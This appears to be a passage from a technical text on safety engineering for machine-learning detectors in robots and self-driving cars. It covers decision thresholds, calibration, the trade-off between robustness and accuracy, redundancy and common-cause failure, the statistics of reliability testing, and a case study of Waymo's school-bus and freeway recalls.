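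### When to raise the alarm

A person detector gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1, and the system acts if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, so the best threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error.

Suppose the score is the true probability *p* that a person is there. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the false alarm costs C_FA. If it does not act, it is wrong with probability *p*, and the miss costs C_M. Acting is cheaper on average when:

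(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_M

Solving for *p* gives the rule:

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training a model on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. A factory can then change the threshold when its costs change, without retraining the model.

Each cost should include only the harm that the decision changes. If braking would prevent only half the harm of a collision, C_M is that half. The following costs are invented:

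| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | €20 | €2,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Brake hard in town, nobody watching the road | €2,000 | €2,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Brake hard in town, attentive driver | €2,000 | €20,000 | 9% |
| Brake hard on a motorway, attentive driver | €50,000 | €20,000 | 71% |

The robot should stop if there is even a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone is in the cell. Workers are inside for two minutes of every hour, so the chance is 1 in 30 before any camera evidence, and the robot may move only when the camera provides strong evidence that the cell is empty. If the detector misses a person who is inside 1% of the time, an "empty" report still leaves a chance of about 1 in 2,900 that someone is inside, which is 34 times the threshold. On these figures the robot should never run, so the factory needs either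 a much better detector or a cell in which a miss does less harm.

In town, braking hard for nothing might cause a €40,000 rear-end collision one time in 20, an average cost of €2,000 per false alarm. If an attentive driver would brake in time in 99 cases out of 100, the expected cost of a miss falls by a factor of 100, and the probability of a person being there at which the car should brake rises from 0.1% to 9%. On a motorway, a sudden stop can kill, so the car should brake hard only if a person is probably there. It can still ease off the accelerator at a much lower probability, because that does little harm if the detector is wrong.

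The rule needs only the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, a ratio that Taylor and colleagues call λ. The threshold is then 1/(1 + λ). This does not require putting a price on an injury, which some engineers object to doing. A team that declines to choose λ and leaves the threshold at 0.5 has in effect chosen λ = 1, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

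The rule assumes that every false alarm costs the same, but if the robot stops unnecessarily 50 times a shift, somebody will probably disable the camera. It also minimises the average cost without guaranteeing a tolerable miss rate, so the team should set the limit on misses first and use costs only to choose among the thresholds that meet it. Taylor and colleagues plan a similar combination, with a guaranteed limit on misses in each weather condition.

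### When the scores are not true probabilities

The rule works only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changed conditions, gives the usual definition, which is that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. It adds that calibration often fails in new conditions, and that the errors can differ by type and size of object.

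*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the cost of poor calibration. When poor calibration leads to the wrong decision, the average extra cost is (C_FA + C_M) multiplied by the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Suppose a car in town with an attentive driver scores a shape as 5% likely to be a person, below its 9% threshold for braking, but 20% of such shapes are people. Not braking costs €4,000 on average and braking costs €1,600, so the bad score adds €2,400 on average.

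The team can correct the scores or move the threshold to compensate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, for someone who sees only the score, no decision rule beats correcting the scores and applying the cost-based threshold. But shapes with the same score can differ widely in how likely they are to be a child. Suppose nine in ten shapes with a score of 5% are shadows, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of being a crouching child. The score is right on average, but the car still fails to brake for the child. Recalibration cannot help, because the detector does not distinguish the two kinds of shape.

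*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured how calibration affects text classifiers that either act automatically or send an item to a person for review. When a wrong action was weighted as 100 reviews, one poorly calibrated classifier using the theoretical threshold had an average loss equivalent to 3.04 reviews per item, compared with 1 for reviewing everything. Recalibration reduced the loss to 1.28, still worse than not using the classifier. For another classifier, the same kind of correction raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.01, because a single adjustment to all scores may not be right for the extreme ones.

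The robot's cost ratio is 100,000 to 1, so it depends on even more extreme scores. To be 95% confident that a score of 1 in 100,000 is not too low, the team would need about 300,000 independent images with that score and no person in any of them. The team could more practically treat the score as a ranking and choose a threshold at which the system meets its miss limit in tests of whole entries into the cell.

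Driving detectors have the same problem. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that a 3D object detector was overconfident even in familiar conditions, though calibrating it afterward helped. Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors in bad weather and found that the YOLO models' confidence scores matched their accuracy most closely, so calibration is worth comparing when choosing a model.

### Ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack

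The idea that resisting attacks must reduce accuracy comes largely from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes a simple task in which one strong clue gives the right answer 95% of the time. The task also has many weak clues that are each barely better than guessing but together give the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly can make all the weak ones point to the wrong answer.

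A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by relying on the weak clues, which makes it vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack, while one that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. More training data would not remove this trade-off.

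Developers usually make models resistant to maliciously altered images by adversarial training, in which they repeatedly search for the most damaging small change to each training image and train on the altered version. Tsipras and colleagues found that this can improve accuracy on unaltered images when there are few training images, but reduces it when there are many.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 resistant image classifiers with ordinary ones. The table shows average results for attacks that change every pixel slightly:

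| Image collection | Ordinary accuracy of resistant models | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger images, 1,000 classes) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel found no published result for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, so he used a similar one. The losses for the two CIFAR collections are therefore approximate, but the ImageNet comparison uses only exact matches. The most resistant ImageNet model was right on 78.8% of ordinary images and 62.1% of attacked ones. The average accuracy of resistant ImageNet models on ordinary images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest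 in the benchmark.

Choosing a better attack-resistant classifier can improve both accuracy and resistance, even if a non-resistant model would be more accurate still. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested resistant classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One scored 75.3% on ordinary images and 38.8% under attack, while another scored 79.1% and 53.1%.

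*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent. The paper measures how far apart images of different classes are in four collections. In CIFAR-10, turning a training image into one of another class requires changing some pixel by at least 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical attack changes pixels by at most 0.031, so it cannot move an image even halfway to another class. The paper proves that a classifier with perfect accuracy and resistance can exist for classes separated in this way, and attributes the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods.

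*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) also argues that the conflict can be resolved. It attributes the conflict to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer only under the training conditions, and proposes that models learn stable causes instead. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that its training method improves both kinds of accuracy.

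Yang and colleagues make a convincing case that an accurate, robust classifier exists for ordinary image collections, but they do not show how to train one. A product team should still expect to lose some accuracy with current methods. If adversarial training raised the miss rate of Pai's airport sign detector by three percentage points, as in the quantisation example, the detector would fail its safety target on ordinary approaches in order to resist an attack that may never happen. The team should set the ordinary accuracy requirement first, accept only as much adversarial training as that requirement allows, and use another source of information to protect against the remaining attacks.

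### A lock in a fire and an urgent update

Suppose a fire cuts the power to an apartment door lock that recognises faces. If the lock opens without power, residents can escape, but a burglar can also get in by cutting the power. Staying locked keeps the burglar out but may trap the residents. Trapping residents is the worse failure because they could die, but the designer rarely has to choose between the two risks, since a mechanical handle on the inside can always open the door while the outside stays locked.

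The conflict is harder to avoid where the lock must also keep people in, as in a dementia ward. A common compromise is a door that opens after someone has pushed it for 15 seconds, or immediately when the fire alarm sounds. Someone could set off the alarm to get out, but the ward can accept that risk and send staff to the door, because a lock that stayed shut during an alarm would be more dangerous. The alarm should reach the lock by a dedicated wire, so that an intruder on the network cannot block it. A gun safe has the opposite priority, so its lock should stay closed when the power fails.

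An urgent security update can also conflict with safety testing. Suppose somebody publishes a way to take over the robot-cell camera, and the maker has a fix within a day but needs three weeks to repeat the safety tests. Waiting leaves the camera open to attack, while installing the fix immediately puts untested software in charge of stopping the robot. Scholz and colleagues state that updates to a model or its configuration must trigger a reassessment of the safety assumptions. The rule is sensible, but the maker still has to decide what to do during those three weeks.

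A temporary measure can often protect the product without changing its safety software. The factory can disconnect the camera from the network, much as the mobile operator blocked the Jeep's open port in 2015. If the camera cannot work offline, the factory can run the robot slowly or stop it. A car maker can disable self-driving until the tests are complete.

The maker can also prepare for this conflict in the original design by running the network software on a separate processor from the detector. A fix to the network software then leaves the detector unchanged, which a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file can confirm. The maker has to retest only the connection between the two processors and the detector's timing. A fix that retrains the detector still needs the full tests.

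Requiring a device to refuse old versions creates a similar problem, because the maker needs to restore the last working version if an update goes wrong. The maker can meet both requirements by combining the old model with the corrected network software and signing the package as a new version.

### Reducing what depends on the model

A monitor is a separate component that can override the model. It works best when it can detect a dangerous output without analysing the scene. Werling and colleagues describe a limit on steering force that works this way, so the strict safety requirement applies mainly to the limit rather than the lane-keeping model.

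A missed person is much harder for a monitor to catch, because "no person" is a plausible output. In the self-parking car described by Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, an emergency brake acts when the object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake can compensate for a badly planned path, but it won't act for a pedestrian the detector misses. To catch misses, the monitor needs information that doesn't come from the detector.

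Scholz and colleagues recommend monitoring at three levels. Checks on the model test for strange inputs and low confidence, checks on the surrounding system compare the model's output with expected behaviour, and a manager for the whole vehicle keeps it within its operating conditions. Monitors can also use simple physics. In a typical three-phase motor, the three currents add up to zero, so adding the three readings can reveal a constant offset in one sensor.

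A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far each input lies from the training data and flags those beyond a chosen threshold. Of the four methods that Scholz and colleagues tested, one worked best on scaled inputs, another on delayed inputs and a third on constant offsets. The detection rate for the largest offsets was 65%. Even if the product entered a safe state at every warning, this would reduce the resulting errors by a factor of just under three, which is useful but far less than a robot cell needs.

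A second sensor can reduce misses much further, depending on how the system combines the two. Suppose each sensor misses one person in 1,000 and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, and that the errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Misses per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two sensors, either can stop the robot | 1 | 1,999 |
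| Two sensors, both must agree | 1,999 | 1 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 3 | 3 |

In a robot cell where false stops have minor consequences, it is suitable to use two sensors that can each stop the robot. A car on a motorway needs both few false stops and few missed hazards, which is a reason to pay for three sensors.

The team can also make false alarms cheaper. If the robot slows to a crawl instead of stopping, and speeds up again by itself when the cell is clear, a false alarm might cost €1 instead of €20. The factory can then afford a lower threshold. This works only if the slow arm cannot injure anyone.

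Restricting operating conditions, for example by ruling out self-driving in dense fog, also reduces the demands on the model. Waymo has restricted the operation of its driverless cars after incidents. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's proposal, the car measures light, fog, rain and its own speed as it drives, and calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car could then slow down when that likelihood drops, instead of stopping at a fixed limit. Because the estimate depends on simulated drives, the fixed limits should remain as a backstop.

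### How ISO 26262 splits a level

ISO 26262 lets a team divide a safety requirement between two components, each with a lower ASIL, if either component can meet the requirement by itself and they are sufficiently independent. The standard permits these splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| ASIL C | C and QM, or B and A |
| ASIL B | B and QM, or A and A |
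| ASIL A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. The team also marks each part with the original level, for example B(D), because it must still integrate and test the two parts together at that level, and the limits on random hardware failures still apply to the whole.

The split into D and QM is attractive for a trained model because the team can develop the model under ordinary quality management and assign the ASIL D requirement to a simple monitor. This is reasonable for steering force, because limiting the force is enough to prevent the hazard. It does not work for a missed pedestrian unless the monitor can detect pedestrians by itself, and a monitor that can do that is no longer simple.

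To show independence, the team must check that a fault in one component cannot spread to the other and that no single cause can disable both. Two copies of the same software are not independent, because they contain the same mistakes. Splitting an ASIL addresses only hardware and software faults, so a camera and a radar could each meet ASIL B and still miss the same child. The team therefore has to measure how often both sensors miss the same person.

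### When both channels fail at once

Suppose two separate channels, such as a camera and a radar, each fail once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both. With a failure rate *q* for each channel, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

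| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

If 5% of failures are shared, the pair fails about 5 times in 100,000 uses, roughly 50 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make this pair only about ten times as reliable, compared with 100 times for an independent pair. A third channel with the same shared weakness would hardly help.

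Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. On 1,255 of those cases, at least two versions failed, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Although the programmers worked separately, some inputs were hard for several of them. A pair of versions still failed together much less often than a typical single version failed, so redundancy helped, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

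Trained models have more in common than those programs do, because their developers often use the same public images and similar network designs. According to Tsipras and colleagues, an attack crafted for one model often works on another because models trained on similar data learn to rely on the same weak clues. *Query2Uncertainty* also tested an ensemble, several copies of a network trained separately, and found that it was overconfident, like the single detector. This suggests that the copies shared a bias, though it does not show how often they missed the same objects.

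*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Those models process text, so the figure does not carry over to cameras. By contrast, the two digit classifiers that Doran trained on the same data got different digits wrong. Training a model twice may therefore remove some errors, but it cannot make up for the lack of crouching workers in the data.

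A second channel should differ from the first in as many ways as possible. For example, an ultrasonic sensor or a rule-based detector could back up a camera that uses a trained model. The channels also need separate power supplies and mountings, and different update passwords so that one stolen password cannot disable both.

The team can estimate the shared fraction by collecting cases where the camera missed someone and checking whether the other sensor missed them too. If the other sensor catches the person in all of 60 independent cases, the team can be 95% confident that the two sensors share less than 5% of the camera's misses. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 entries, collecting 60 cases takes about 60,000 entries. Staged tests with crouching workers and glare would be faster, but they measure the shared fraction only under those conditions.

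Even this result would not be enough for the strictest robot cell, which allows one missed entry in 120 million. Two channels that share 5% of their failures would miss about 6,000 times as many entries as that limit allows, and two fully independent channels would still miss 120 times as many. The factory would still have to slow the arm or put up a fence whose gate cuts the robot's power when opened.

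## Testing before release and checking in service

Some limits, such as one missed worker in 120 million entries, are too low for a factory to confirm by testing. A short calculation shows how much testing any limit requires. If a maker can't do that much before release, part of the checking has to happen while people use the product.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, and the occasions are independent. The chance of no failure in *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a product right at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

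(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very nearly −*p*, so:

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for failures per hour, where showing that the rate is below λ takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Function | Highest tolerable rate | Failure-free testing needed | What that would take |
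|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum recognises a cable | 1 in 100 encounters | 300 encounters | A few days in a test flat |
| Aircraft detects a No Entry sign | 2 in 10,000 encounters | 15,000 encounters | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| Robot cell at PL d | 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours | 100 cells running non-stop for 3.4 years |
| Robot cell at its strictest | 1 in 120 million entries | 360 million entries | 1,000 cells, six entries an hour, for 6.8 years |
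| Car without an attentive driver | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 1,000 cars driving non-stop for 34 years |

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculation to road deaths. Using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were similar to that of human drivers.

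A good product can easily fail such a test. A fleet with half the tolerable death rate has a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the tolerable rate has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The team has to set these rules before the test begins, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass almost any product.

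The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real use, that the product stays the same throughout and that somebody notices every failure. A retrained model is a different product, so strictly speaking its count restarts at zero.

### Why the worst failures are the hardest to rule out

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered limits such as one failure in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours of testing to confirm. They examined two ways to avoid that much testing. Reliability growth models predict future failures from the rate at which testers have been finding faults, but they also need an impractical amount of testing to support such a low rate. Redundant programs help only if they fail independently, and nobody can confirm that at such low rates without equally long tests.

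Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. If a team starts with no view of the failure rate and sees no failure in *t* hours, the chance of a further *s* hours without one is:

P(no failure in the next *s* hours) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining tests with other evidence, such as good development practice. They concluded that this lets a team demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the strictest limits.

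A limit ten times lower needs ten times as much testing, so the most severe failures, which have the lowest limits, are the hardest to rule out by testing alone. A vacuum's maker can demonstrate everything it needs to in a week, but a car maker cannot test for long enough to show that the car meets its strictest limit. Testing the car is still worthwhile, because 15,000 hours without a failure would rule out any failure rate above one in 5,000 hours, and many bad designs would fail well before then. But if the limit is one in 100 million hours, it is 20,000 times lower than the rate those tests can demonstrate, so the maker has to provide other evidence or make the car depend less on the model.

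### Ways to manage with less testing

Simulation is the cheapest way to collect more test hours. A thousand simulated cars running at ten times real speed would cover 300 million hours in 3.4 years. These hours are equivalent to road hours only if simulated images affect the detector as real ones do and dangerous situations occur as often as on the road. Simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain, because it can't reveal failures in situations nobody programmed, such as encounters with a new type of scooter. If such situations cause half of a car's dangerous failures, running more simulated hours will not reveal that half.

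Targeted tests concentrate on dangerous conditions. In the earlier example, dense fog occurred in 1 encounter in 2,000, and a car could miss 1 stationary vehicle in 10,000 in such fog. Testing only in fog takes 30,000 encounters, compared with 60 million if the team waits for fog to occur in ordinary driving. This reduction depends on knowing how common fog is and having a complete list of dangerous conditions.

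Near misses, such as hard braking, are far more common than accidents, so a team can measure their rate sooner. Measuring the rate of minor accidents also takes less driving than measuring the rate of fatal ones. Kalra and Paddock's US rate for injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, and showing that a car matches it would take only 3.9 million failure-free miles. To draw conclusions about deaths from near misses or minor accidents, the team has to assume that the ratio of these events to deaths is stable. Among human drivers that ratio reflects human mistakes, and a detector makes different ones. A car that never detects a pedestrian does not brake hard for him, so its log may contain no near miss even if it passes half a metre from him.

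Bayesian methods let a team use what it already knows, for instance from an earlier version. Suppose the team is 90% sure that its car just meets the limit of one failure in 100 million hours, and sees a 10% chance of a serious flaw that causes one failure in a million hours. After a million hours without a failure, the chance of the flaw falls to 4%, so with 1/300 of the usual testing the team is 96% confident that the car meets the limit. If the possible flaw would only double the allowed failure rate, the same test lowers the chance of the flaw only from 10% to 9.9%. The shorter test therefore depends on assuming that the car either meets the limit or is far worse, and the team has to justify that assumption.

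For most products, targeted tests are the best of these methods, because the team can check its assumptions about frequency against field data. Bayesian calculations are useful mainly when a sceptic chooses the starting beliefs.

A maker can also limit its fleet's growth to the pace at which it gathers evidence of reliability. After *t* hours of operation without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the next *t* hours will bring no more than three failures on average. Three failures are acceptable if each one tangles a cable, but not if each one kills a pedestrian. A driverless car should therefore start with a human at the wheel who can prevent most of the harm while the car accumulates operating hours.

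### Monitoring products in use

A detector that misses someone records an empty scene, so the maker needs an independent record of what was there. A robot vacuum's bumper provides one, because every bump against something the camera did not report is a miss. A factory can put a switch on the cell door and compare its log with the camera's. A car usually detects a pedestrian as it gets closer, and software can then search the earlier images to find when it should have detected them. People the car never detects will still be missing from that record, so the maker also needs outside reports.

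Conditions can change while the model stays the same. In an earlier example, the robot-cell system failed on one in 100,000 ordinary entries and one in 100 unusual ones, and 1% of entries were unusual. If a new shift pattern raises that share to 5%, the overall failure rate rises almost fivefold. The factory can detect the change without waiting for an accident by logging light levels and postures and comparing them with its test conditions.

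The maker should also decide before launch how many incidents will trigger action. If the tolerable rate would produce one incident every two months, three or more in one month would happen by chance only 1.4% of the time, so three is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. One incident should be enough if it could have killed someone or if engineers can trace it to the design.

After an update, the team can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and review only those where the two act differently. If they differ in one scene in 1,000, a million scenes leave 1,000 to review. However, the recordings have to include the situation the update affects, and they cannot show how other drivers would have responded to a different action. The team should therefore keep a permanent set of scenes for every known hazard and add each new incident to it.

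### Waymo and the school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an unusually detailed public record of faults, fixes and later incidents:

| Recall filed | Vehicles | Fault | Fix installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters closed freeway construction zones | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
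| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes and keeps driving | Not yet ready |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moves off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

The figures for the school-bus and construction-zone recalls come from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing date and the state of the fixes for the November recalls come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Their vehicle count comes from a weaker source, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car site AutoSpies.

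US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses. In the school-bus filing, the company says that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. The car had detected the bus, so a test of the detector's miss rate would not have revealed the fault.

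The earliest known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, occurred on 22 September 2025, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Every car had the fix 56 days later. Installing it took 12 days because Waymo owns the cars and could update them all itself, whereas the 2015 Jeep recall took almost two years to reach 99% of vehicles. Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

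*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 violations recorded by cameras on its buses. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, they had a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

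At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

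The remote assistant was a fallback, and fallbacks also need a limit on how often they can fail. Suppose a car asks for help at one bus in ten and the assistants are wrong 1% of the time. The fleet would then pass one bus in 1,000, even if its software made no mistakes of its own. A car that has already stopped can usually stay put safely, so Waymo could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so "better than human drivers" is also a weak target for this hazard.

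In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations it had identified came after the fix, according to another Reuters report, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, so removing one cause did not solve the problem. The violation rate may still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer. If cars had passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

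Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Its safety chief has spoken of thousands of school-bus encounters a week. By the rule of three, 2,000 encounters a week over 20 school weeks with no citations would put the violation rate below about 1 in 13,000, if every violation led to a citation. Many buses may not carry cameras, so the true limit is probably higher.

### Closed freeway lanes

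Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) quotes its staff at the launch as saying that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction zones there can differ from those on city streets. The company therefore knew about this hazard before the incidents began.

Waymo's June 2026 filing lists 13 incidents in which its cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes because they failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

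Waymo sent its recall notice to NHTSA on 17 June and an amended one with the dates of the fix on 2 July. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received new software. Waymo may have tested the software thoroughly before then, but nine days of service could not have shown that the fix worked, particularly in a kind of construction zone that the tests had not included.

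Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' summary of the latest filing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It based the ban on three cars that entered a construction zone near Burlingame and one that tried to pass highway patrol cars slowing traffic, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The DMV dated these incidents to 5 and 6 November, so the three on 9 November may be separate. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

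The June filing covers 13 incidents in 38 days, and the later count is 11 in 40 days. The fix may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the company expanded its California service area in August. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it helped without knowing how many construction zones the cars encountered.

Waymo should have to supply that number before it returns to the freeways. If the DMV tolerated one wrongful entry in 10,000 encounters with a closed lane, the company would need 30,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet with safety drivers that met 500 closures a day could reach that total in two months. Waymo would also have to leave the relevant software unchanged during that time, or show that any changes did not affect how the cars handle closures.

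Other recalls also concern what the car did after detecting a hazard. AutoSpies reports that in the case behind the manual-traffic recall, a car stopped for an officer on 8 May, lost sight of him behind cross-traffic and moved into a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Test scenes for these hazards therefore have to run until the hazard is over, because a test that ends when the car detects the officer or the bus would miss the failure.

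### A low injury rate and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The newest comparison, by Waymo itself, covers 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reported difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. If the human figure is right, the reduction would be at least about 87% even allowing for chance.

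The reduction in crashes with any injury is 82%, or 841 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo increases the figure for human drivers to allow for injuries that drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters, by a rough calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides an independent check. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes but a 4% higher overall crash rate in Austin. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the software release that caused the school-bus fault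 and before public freeway service began.

Some critics think the comparison with the average human driver is too easy, because that average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a careful person in a new car. It matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with all of these drivers and cars.

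Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the company has not passed their test. Its record includes at least one death. *Data*, a newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and was then hit by another vehicle. Waymo may not have been to blame, but a test that counts every death involving its cars has to include this one. The miles were also driven on many software versions, mostly before the current one, and the August 2025 release shows that an update can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed.

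The repeated failures do not appear in these injury figures because none of the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall filing and none of the reported closed-lane incidents caused a collision. The injury count does include a child whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica in January 2026, although Waymo claims that the car braked harder than an attentive human would have. Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so even a serious crash in a freeway construction zone would not appear in the comparison.

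A specific failure may injure people and still hardly change the fleet's average injury rate. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 200 stopped school buses a year, and one pass in 5,000 injured a child. That would mean one injured child every 25 years, while the fleet, at its recent mileage and injury rate, would have about 140 injury crashes a year from all causes. A fleet ten times larger with the same fault would injure a child every two and a half years, and the average would look the same. Something similar is already happening with ordinary crashes. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

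The average injury rate and specific failures should inform different decisions. The low injury rate on city streets is a good reason to let Waymo keep operating there. It does not justify passing school buses, because children boarding a bus face that risk however safe the cars are elsewhere. California's order follows this reasoning by stopping only the freeway service, whose record so far consists of two suspensions and a fix that did not last. Waymo's supporters could object that the ban sends passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. They may be right, but their evidence comes from surface streets.

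## Assurance cases for machine-learning components

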